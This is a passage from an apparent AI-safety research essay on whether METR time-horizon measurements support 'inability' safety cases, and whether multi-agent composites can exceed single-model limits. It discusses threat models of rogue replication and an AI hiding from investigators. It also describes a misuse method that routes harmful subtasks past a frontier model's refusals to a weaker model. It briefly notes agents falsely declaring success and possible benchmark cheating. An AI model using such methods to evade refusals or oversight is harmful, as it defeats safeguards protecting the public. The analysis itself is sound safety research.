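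That would make the horizons of the best models too high. Treating every task over eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. METR also added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to noise-free data. The result suggests that the true horizons could be about 30% lower, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent estimates by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's published tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a few published machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

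Other errors understate horizons. METR bases a task's length on the people who completed it and ignores those who tried and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as individual people differ from each other, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. For Opus 4.6, that could mean nearly 28 hours instead of 12. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

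Researchers know how fast time horizons are growing much better than they know how long any particular horizon is. Forecasters mostly care about the trend, but a safety case depends on the length itself. The developer can't rely on corrections that lower the estimate unless it can also rule out the ones that raise it.

### The cost of longer tasks

Longer tasks would restore some precision, and METR's November update added them, but they are expensive to calibrate. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, as Lee points out, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, making the longest tasks twice as long keeps the set useful for only another 3.6 months. METR had already run into this problem after expanding the set in January. Its *February 2026 progress report*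 (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost everything in it.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building as a hacking test. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The institute had planted no route for attackers, so the model had to find its own. The institute stressed that its results show minimum capabilities, not upper limits. A model that passes every time may be able to do harder tasks, so the test can't provide the upper limit that an inability argument needs.

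### Much shorter horizons in real work

The best evidence for the premise comes from inside AI companies. In its report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula converts these percentages into rough horizons. Using the geometric midpoint of each band of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), it gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October figure is about one-eighteenth of a working week. This horizon is doubling about every five months, more slowly than the benchmark horizon.

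The gap at 80% reliability looks larger still. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon for internal work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks. The horizons predicted on METR's scale from the models' general benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. These predictions are extrapolations from a rule of thumb linking benchmark scores to time horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even if the ratios were ten times too high, the horizons for real work would still be three or four times shorter than predicted.

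Other tests also suggest that current models fall below the threshold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two with the highest general benchmark scores. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole result than when a program checks it.

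Part of the explanation is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of how they differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. But tidy tasks were useful for an inability argument while models failed them, because an agent that can't finish a 20-hour job with clear instructions and no opponent is unlikely to manage a harder version with police looking for it. Once the agent can finish the tidy job, the developer can no longer make that inference and needs direct evidence about whether the agent can do the messy one.

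To compare its internal data with the threshold, a developer has to measure both on the same scale. METR's old ceiling of 20 hours is based on the time newcomers need, and in METR's comparison newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI based its estimates on researchers who know their projects, that difference could account for much of Naam's gap, leaving a factor of roughly two to eight. But a task that takes a newcomer 20 hours would take an insider about one to four hours, and OpenAI's October horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes falls inside that range. This conversion is rough because the ratio comes from a handful of problems at one organisation. Still, the short horizons in real work don't show that OpenAI's models are well below METR's old ceiling.

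The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Before a developer can use an average, it has to know which kinds of work the harm depends on. AI also sped up research at Anthropic despite performing poorly on messy tasks, and METR estimated that the speedup was probably about twofold, as Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

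In the company data, agents still fail at most real tasks that take an insider half a day or more. This is good evidence that a model couldn't carry out months of difficult research unaided. It is weaker evidence that a model couldn't cause harm that takes a day or two of work, since agents already complete about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Where the premise may still hold

The premise is easiest to defend for weaker models, which companies still release alongside their best ones. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, but that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had not. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network. Evaluators still have tasks that are too hard for models like these, so they can find an upper bound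 on what the models can do.

Even then, a large multiple can make a model seem safer than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models with a method that allows difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of length. A model with a three-minute horizon is 400 times below a 20-hour threshold, but a small improvement could raise its horizon to 30 minutes, which is only 40 times below.

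Work that depends on judgement is a second candidate. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which cited an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded. A choice of research direction may take months to show results, and people may still disagree about whether it was a good one.

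The gap in judgement could support the premise for automated AI research, because progress there depends partly on deciding what is worth trying. The developer would still have to show that the harm requires better judgement than the model has. That looks doubtful for hacking after Zero Energy, where the model had to work out its own way into the network. METR's results also don't establish how quickly the gap is closing, which a developer would need to know before relying on it for another six months.

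The premise may also hold where the harm requires high reliability. For example, an AI system hiding from investigators might get only one chance, so a 50% success rate would not be enough. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. If both horizons grow at the current pace, the 80% horizon will reach 12 hours about a year after the 50% horizon did. A developer who can show that the harm requires 80% reliability therefore gains about a year.

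But measurement errors make this version of the argument riskier. METR's analysis suggests that correcting for noise in the human times would raise 80% horizons, perhaps by about 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves raises recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. The same changes tend to lower the 50% horizon. A developer that switches from the 50% to the 80% horizon to gain margin is therefore using a figure that probably understates what its model can do.

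## The composition objection

Any time horizon a developer uses for the second premise describes one agent working alone. The composition objection is that a system need not share the limits of its parts. A chain of AI agents might complete a task that none of them could complete alone, just as a relay team can cover a distance that would exhaust any one of its runners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how dangerous capabilities could emerge when a group overcomes limitations that had made its members safer, such as a lack of long-term planning and memory.

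### A weak form and a strong form

The weak form of the objection is that the bridging premise is unsupported, because nobody has shown that composite systems built from the model stay below the threshold. The strong form is that the premise is false, because somebody could build a composite system that reaches the threshold.

The weak form is enough to defeat a safety case, because the developer has to persuade readers who start by presuming that the system is unsafe, but it doesn't show that the system is dangerous. The strong form needs its own evidence, either a working composite system or a good reason to think one would work, and that evidence has to concern the harm in question. For example, a group of agents that can write a large program may still be unable to hide from the police for a month.

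The premise requires only an upper bound, meaning some reason to think that combining instances can't multiply the horizon by more than a certain factor. A developer could fairly object to a demand for exhaustive testing, since nobody can test every composite system, but the weak form doesn't make that demand.

Neither form assumes that the composite system has goals of its own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents with complementary skills. The agents might form something like a company, or trade in a market where prices coordinate their work without anyone directing it. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent, partly because simple systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent". An inability argument can leave that question open, because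 a set of scripts with no goals of its own could still complete a harmful task for someone who wants it done.

### Four ways to combine short runs

Before an instance runs out of context or loses track of the task, it can write notes on what it has done and what remains, and a fresh instance can continue from them. This gets around the limit on how much context one instance can hold, provided the notes contain what the next one needs. METR's autocompaction scaffold, which didn't seem to help GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was a minimal version of this method.

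Someone can also run many attempts in parallel and keep the best. If an agent completes a task one time in ten, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including at least one success. This figure assumes that the attempts fail independently, and the method is useful only if someone can recognise the success.

Mixing models helps when they have different weaknesses. One company's model may find a bug that another company's model keeps missing, or a strong model may write a plan that cheaper ones carry out. The safety of one model then depends partly on which other models people can pair it with, including some that its developer doesn't control.

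Finally, a person can direct the work by deciding what to try, giving the model short jobs and judging the results, so the model never has to sustain a long task.

Composite systems can already be very large. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

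### Divisible and indivisible tasks

The benefit of each of these methods depends on the task. A task is divisible if people or software can split it into short pieces, check them and join them again. METR leaves out work that anyone could "trivially" split, such as the thousand one-hour maths problems or a search for a few facts in ten million words of text.

A time horizon measured on what remains therefore provides little evidence about a harm whose work can be split into pieces, even if that work takes thousands of hours in total. The developer has to compare the horizon with the longest indivisible piece. An estimate that the harm takes "months of expert work" doesn't give the length of that piece.

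Many tasks also fall between those that split trivially and those that don't split at all. A 40-hour programming project can't be cut into 40 independent jobs without some thought, but a competent engineer could divide it into modules, decide how they should connect, and test each one. Such a project would meet METR's definition of a long task, although a composite system might do far better on it than a single agent. Finding out how much better would require running the composite system.

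### How the feared harms divide

Searching software for security flaws is probably the most easily divided work in the recurring threat models. Different instances can read different files, and a program can often confirm a suspected flaw by triggering it. The search is a short task on METR's scale, however much code there is. Other parts of a cyberattack are harder to divide. An intruder in a defended network has to react to the defenders, and a failed attempt may alert them. In biological misuse, a model could answer many separate questions, but somebody would have to do slow laboratory work to check the answers. METR's 2025 assessment left out misuse, so it didn't cover the threat model with the most easily divided work.

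Only some parts of automated AI research are easy to divide up and check. A lab can run many experiments at once, and a score often shows whether a change helped, but deciding which experiments are worth running is harder to divide up or check. OpenAI's agents succeeded three times as often at monitoring training runs as at writing code for the systems that run its models. A composite system has to do every kind of work a project needs, so its weakest skill can limit it even when its average performance is high.

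The time needed to check results also matters more for AI research than for misuse, because the harm feared from AI research is defined by speed. Human review limits the speedup however many instances work in parallel, and METR relied on this limit in 2025. An attacker looking for a way into a system can often check results slowly and still succeed.

In rogue replication, the work of earning money is easy to divide. Many copies could each do short paid jobs, and a failed job would lose one fee. Staying hidden is harder to divide because every copy leaves traces, one mistake may expose the others, and the group can't try again after investigators have shut it down. Copies with no contact would be harder to trace as a group, but they couldn't organise a common defence. Adding copies may even make staying hidden harder, so a single agent's limits are better evidence about this task than about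 a search through code.

### The arithmetic of splitting and checking

A simple model shows what composition can add when a task does divide. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are human working time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

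p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, found that a curve with this property fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's curve did, though it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

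In Ord's model, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 2^(−20) chance, or about one in a million, of completing a harmful task that requires 40 hours of work. If a script splits the task into 40 one-hour pieces and gives each to a fresh instance, each instance has a 70.7% chance of success. All 40 have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.707^40, which is again about one in a million. Dividing a task makes no difference in this model, so an hour-long task is exactly as hard as six ten-minute ones.

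The whole job is much more likely to succeed if automatic tests, another model or a person checks each piece before the next instance builds on it. Suppose the checker never makes a mistake and each piece gets up to five attempts. All five attempts at a piece fail about 0.2% of the time, so the whole job succeeds 92% of the time. It takes about 56 one-hour attempts on average, only 16 more than the version without checks.

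Real checkers miss some errors. Suppose that the number of attempts is unlimited, and that the checker accepts every correct result and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If one attempt at a piece succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n accepted pieces are correct is

(1 + f(1 − p)/p)^(−n)

The 40-hour job has an 85% chance of success if the checker passes 1% of wrong results, but only a 20% chance if it passes 10%. For an even chance, the checker can pass no more than about 4% of wrong results.

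Splitting the task therefore helps only when combined with checking, because it lets the checker catch errors early. If the only check came at the end and was perfect, the agent would need about a million attempts on average to succeed, each involving the full 40 hours of work. If that final check passed even 1% of wrong results, only about one in 10,000 accepted results would be correct.

As the pieces get shorter, the composite system's horizon approaches h/f, because the checker removes all but a fraction f of the failures. A checker that misses 5% of errors could extend a two-hour horizon to 40 hours, and one that misses 25% could do the same for a ten-hour horizon. A developer can investigate the bridging premise in this form by asking how well the available checks catch errors in the work that the harm involves.

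### If failure rates fall during a task

Ord no longer thinks that the failure rate is constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. The revised formula is

p = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

where k is about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. A k of 1 would give back the constant rate. OpenAI's internal figures point the same way. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. If doubling the length squared the chance, they would have completed about 21% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%.

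The table repeats the calculation for the constant rate, for Ord's revised curve, and for METR's formula with a β of 1, which roughly matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each case the agent has a two-hour horizon and the job takes 40 hours.

| How the job is done | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's formula (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | 1 in a million | 1.5% | 4.8% |
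| 40 pieces, no checks | 1 in a million | 1 in 90 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 40 pieces, perfect checker, up to five attempts each | 92% | 77% | 85% |
| 40 pieces, unlimited attempts, checker passes 1% of wrong results | 85% | 79% | 82% |
| 40 pieces, unlimited attempts, checker passes 10% of wrong results | 20% | 10% | 14% |

The choice of curve changes the estimate for a single run by a factor of up to 50,000. Current data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, because Ord's revised curve and METR's formula fit them about equally well and differ mainly for very short and very long tasks. With a checker in place, the choice of curve matters much less than the checker's error rate.

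Splitting a task across fresh instances without checks makes success less likely under Ord's revised curve and METR's formula, because each instance starts again at the stage where agents fail most often. Part of this reduction may not be real. Ord noted in the first paper that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can make the failure rate seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

### What the calculation assumes

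All of these figures assume that failures are independent, so that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest otherwise, since the model failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. If one piece in 20 is beyond the model however often it tries, a 40-piece job has at most a 13% chance of success. For even odds, the model must be able to do more than 98% of the pieces. A different model or a person could take over the pieces where it gets stuck, which is one reason mixing matters. The checker's mistakes may not be independent either, because a model that reviews its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made it.

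The calculation also assumes that someone knows in advance what the 40 pieces are, and that the pieces will fit together without problems. A test can show that a piece meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Two modules can each pass their tests and still fail when combined. Finally, the calculation assumes that a failed attempt only wastes time, which isn't true when an opponent is watching.

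Relaxing these assumptions would usually lower the composite system's chances of success. But the calculation leaves out some things that would raise them, such as going back to repair an earlier piece when a later one exposes the fault.

### A million steps without an error

An experiment with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle nearly meets all of these assumptions. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. The leading reasoning models of 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

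*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for each move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt, so no call had to handle a long history. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, calls this approach atomic decomposition and notes that it stops errors from accumulating through the context.

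The system had no outside checker and relied on voting. For each move, it collected answers until one of them was ahead of every other by k votes, with k set to three. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, about the rate the researchers saw for short answers, a million perfect moves in a row would be practically impossible without voting. With voting, the chance is 35% if the winning move needs a two-vote lead and 99.9% if it needs a three-vote lead.

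Voting thus does the same job as a checker that misses a small fraction of errors. In the 40-hour example with a constant failure rate, requiring a lead of five votes would give a 62% chance of success, with about 12 attempts per piece. But the system has to recognise when two answers agree. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches, which works for a move in a puzzle. Two instances that each write an hour's worth of code will almost never produce the same text, so the system would need another way to tell whether their answers are equivalent.

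Errors were not fully independent even here. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong, but over the full puzzle the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. The researchers discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. This reduced the problem, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

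The experiment establishes the logical point behind the objection, that a composite system can sustain a long task even if no single model can. Models working alone go wrong within a few hundred moves at most, but a composite system built from a small model made more than a million without a mistake. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a composite system could cause one of the feared harms. Each piece of the task had one correct answer, a short description captured the whole state of the puzzle, and a wrong vote did no damage. The researchers also supplied the strategy, although it was the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one.

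A million moves also doesn't imply a long time horizon. At one move per second, a person would need about 12 days to solve the puzzle by hand, but a programmer could write a short program to do it in minutes, so it could count as a short task on METR's scale. Meyerson and colleagues say it remains to be seen which tasks most resist this kind of decomposition. In a preliminary extension, they had agents split problems themselves and vote on the proposed splits, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

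They also expect decomposition to make AI safer, because people can audit narrow agents more easily and small models can do most of the work. That is plausible when a company builds and monitors the whole system. But if the person running the system is the threat, decomposition can make misuse harder to detect, because no single request has to reveal the system's purpose.

### METR's best-of-all-agents calculation

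METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment bears on choosing and mixing because it includes the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. That horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without the tasks that METR considered potentially faulty, the figures were 15 hours 35 minutes and 3 hours 28 minutes. The imaginary agent's horizon was roughly four times as long in both cases.

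METR warned that the figure has a significant upward bias. The calculation picks the luckiest agent for each task after the results are in, and some of the winning runs may have involved cheating. METR did not believe anyone could build a composite agent that came close to this performance with only one attempt per task.

That last condition matters a great deal because someone who can run every agent and test every result doesn't have to guess beforehand which agent will succeed. METR's tasks are scored automatically, so choosing afterwards would be feasible for work of that kind, but not for tasks where nobody can recognise a good result or where failed attempts do damage. The figure is therefore a rough guide to what choosing and mixing might have added on tasks with a reliable check, and some of the gain is due to luck and cheating. Even half of that gain would have mattered, because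 METR's upper projection for April 2026 was already within a factor of 1.5 of its 20-hour ceiling.

### Do hard tasks resist division?

A defender of the bridging premise can reply that hard long tasks can't be divided into pieces in advance. In METR's debugging example, nobody can write the instructions for the twelfth repair until the eleventh has exposed the next problem. This is a serious reply because the calculation assumed that somebody knew the plan from the start.

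But a task can still be divisible when each step depends on earlier ones. Every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it, yet one call could hand the task to the next because the position of the disks contained everything the next call needed. A task is hard to divide when the next worker needs a lot of what earlier workers learned and that knowledge is hard to write down. For example, a programmer can list the repairs already tried, but it is harder to pass on a sense of which parts of the system to distrust.

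METR's finding that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers gives a rough idea of how much missing context slows work. A person who spends 40 hours on a job builds up context along the way, whereas a fresh instance that joins at hour 30 has only the notes. If this makes each one-hour piece as hard as a five-hour task, the chance of completing the whole job falls from 85% to 16%, assuming a constant failure rate and a checker that passes 1% of wrong results. If each piece becomes as hard as an 18-hour task, the chance is practically zero. Good notes would reduce this effect, but lost context could still keep the bridging premise true even where the checks are good.

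People can manage this difficulty, since long projects in human organisations survive when staff leave and others take over. *Distributional AGI Safety* compares groups of limited agents to corporations for a similar reason. But companies also depend on employees who stay for years and remember why earlier decisions were made. A composite system of short-lived instances has no such employees, so it needs either very good records or a person to fill that role.

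The reply is also strong where nobody can quickly judge whether a step was right. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring is a form of checking, so a model with this weakness would also be a poor checker in a composite system doing similar work.

The reply is weaker as a general defence, because it considers only how a human expert would do the job, and a composite system can take another route. An expert might find a flaw in a program through a long, indivisible chain of insights. A thousand instances of a model might instead find a different flaw by examining every function and testing each suspicion, which they can do as short, separate tasks. To support the bridging premise, a developer would have to show that every practical route to the harm includes at least one piece that is too long for the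 model and that nobody can divide, check easily or give to a person. A developer could plausibly show this for hiding from determined investigators, but would struggle to show it for finding flaws in software.

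## Systems built from many model instances

Since 2024, researchers have run many experiments testing whether groups of model instances can sustain real work for longer than their individual members can. Some groups finished projects that were far too long for any one member, while others did worse than a single agent with the same budget.

### Two safe models that are unsafe together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed early on that testing models one at a time misses what combinations can do. They considered an adversary with access to a frontier model, which is very capable but refuses harmful requests, and a weaker open model, which rarely refuses. The adversary gives the difficult but harmless parts of a job to the frontier model and the easy but harmful parts to the weaker one. The frontier model never produces anything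 harmful, so testing its refusals would reveal no problem.

In one experiment, the adversary tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. It succeeded more than 40% of the time with one pair of models, although neither model alone succeeded more than about 3% of the time. Jones and colleagues also had a single model do both parts of the work, to test whether the gain came from splitting the work or from mixing the models. That helped very little and sometimes lowered the success rate, so the gain came from mixing. The exact rates are uncertain because another model, GPT-4, graded the results.

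The study was about misuse, not task length. Each job was short enough for one script, and the frontier models failed because they refused. The study's formal definitions count a set of identical copies as a single model, because the adversary gains only when the models have different strengths. The composition objection, however, also covers copies of one model.

Accurate tests of each model led to the wrong conclusion about the pair, and this is the lesson that carries over. Jones and colleagues also want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could complete a dangerous combination. A safety case that covers combinations can therefore go out of date when another company releases a model.

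### A C compiler written by 16 instances

In February 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a much longer project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6, starting from scratch and without internet access, wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor.

In a simple scaffold, each instance picked a piece of work, claimed it by writing a small file to a shared folder, finished it and merged the result into the common code. A loop then started a fresh instance in its place. No agent was in charge, and new instances learned the state of the project from notes and progress files that earlier ones had left.

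Over two weeks, the group used nearly 2,000 sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting compiler has 100,000 lines of code. It can build a working version of Linux for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

Even if all 16 instances ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours. Nobody timed a person on the same project, but a person would clearly need much longer than the 12-hour horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6, because finishing in 12 hours would mean writing more than two lines of code per second.

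The compiler also has serious gaps. It relies on GCC, the established open-source compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still faulty. The programs it produces are slow. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining problems but did not fully succeed. Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. According to Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might write.

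### A web browser written by hundreds of agents

In January, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had hundreds of agents work on a web browser for close to a week. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they wrote over a million lines of code. In another experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one programming framework to another. That code passed the company's automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

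The failed designs are at least as informative as the one that worked. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin first asked a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5, to plan and build a browser engine. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and repeatedly declared success far too early.

Cursor then tried a group of agents with equal status that coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes.

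In the final design, planners divide the project into tasks and write no code. They can pass parts of the project to sub-planners, which divide them further. Each worker takes one task, does it on a private copy of the code, and returns the result with a note about problems and findings. The system ran for a week without human intervention and made ten million tool calls. The Decoder reported that the browser it built displayed web pages recognisably but with visible glitches. Earlier that month, the programmer Simon Willison had predicted that AI-assisted development wouldn't produce such a browser before 2029.

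Cursor's experience also differs from the splitting-and-checking calculation, which assumed that each piece had to be right before the next could build on it. When Cursor demanded fully correct code at every step, a single small error could halt the whole system. Letting a small, steady number of errors through and repairing them later worked better. In a later run, the agents restored a badly broken codebase to working order within a few days. A composite system can therefore manage with an imperfect checker if its mistakes are easy to undo, as they are in most programming but not in hiding from investigators.

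### How much the group contributed

Neither project had a control, such as one agent with the same model, tests and budget. Carlini first built the loop of fresh sessions to keep a single instance working, and added parallel instances afterwards. The loop, the notes and the tests may explain why the work continued for so long, and the 16 parallel instances may mainly have made it faster. People can build all of these around a model, so it doesn't matter for the bridging premise which was responsible. But the answer affects what evaluators should test, because one agent in a good loop is much cheaper to run than a large group.

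The individual models were also strong. Carlini had set the same project for every model in the Claude 4 series. The early ones could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Cursor's failed single agent used Opus 4.5, while its successful group used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company told Fortune (2026) that newer models stay coherent for much longer. A short time horizon is therefore some evidence that groups of the model will struggle too. But a modest improvement in the model can be enough for a group to succeed where it previously failed, so a developer can't rely on tests of a composite system built from an older model when assessing a newer one.

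Both projects used far more computation than a typical evaluation. The compiler project used about 67 times as many tokens as METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for each attempt at a task, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Cursor's project used trillions of tokens. A large budget makes a result less relevant to a safety case only if the people in the threat model couldn't afford it, and many of them could afford $20,000.

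The biggest reservation is that both goals were easy to check. People have used C compilers for decades and have written extensive tests for them. Carlini put most of the effort into tests and feedback, and found that the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem.

While the 16 agents building a new compiler had hundreds of separate failing tests, each could take a different one. Compiling Linux was one large task, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a few files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve those few files, so each agent could work on a different set. The agents could then divide the task, but only because a person had thought of the method and a correct compiler already existed.

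People also contributed to the browser. Cursor rewrote its instructions between runs because the first version used a design that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin says humans provided the taste, judgement and direction.

An attacker looking for software flaws may have checks as good as these. Neither project shows what a group of model instances can do when nobody can tell whether a step has worked, or when someone is trying to stop the group. Both companies sell the tools they were testing, and companies are more likely to publicise projects that succeed.

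### Groups that did worse than one agent

Results from controlled comparisons are more mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team with up to four members. In the first kind, members worked separately and software joined their answers; in the second, a coordinator assigned the work; in the third, members debated as equals; and the fourth combined a coordinator with discussion among members. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. Teams and single agents had the same total number of steps, so a single agent had more steps than any one team member.

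| Type of task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |

The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the best teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an increase of 80%. Averaged over all results, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

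The researchers compared records of the runs to explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one team member could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft an item in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting. A team created separate jobs for looking up the recipe and checking an inventory that every member could already see, then used up its budget on messages.

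This supports the reply that sequential work resists division, but only up to a point. The Minecraft example took three steps, which a single agent could easily sustain, so there was no limit on task length for a team to overcome. Kim and colleagues also found that teams generally stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Single agents were above that level on the Minecraft tasks and below it on the financial tasks, so the contrast between the two can't be due to sequence alone. On a harmful task far beyond its horizon, a single model's success rate is near zero, well below that level. In all three task sets where single agents succeeded less than 45% of the time, the best kind of team did better, although the difference was tiny for command-line work.

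Kim and colleagues estimated from the records that errors multiplied about 17-fold when team members worked without checking each other, and about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed their work. The effect on final results was much smaller, with teams failing 10–30% more often than single agents. The researchers also built a statistical model that picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. A developer might use such a model to predict whether a team would help with a harmful task, but not to put a reliable limit on how much it would help.

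### Teams with the same number of agent-hours

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to the comparison that the bridging premise needs. Agents had 12 hours for each of 12 difficult tasks, including speeding up code for graphics chips, designing a structure and rewriting a mathematical proof so that a computer can check it. An automatic scorer graded every attempt, and the agents could call it as they worked. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model.

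The researchers compared three ways of using 100 agents: 100 agents working alone, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. In the first two setups, only the best result counted. Members of a team shared a forum where they could post and read notes, and no agent directed the others.

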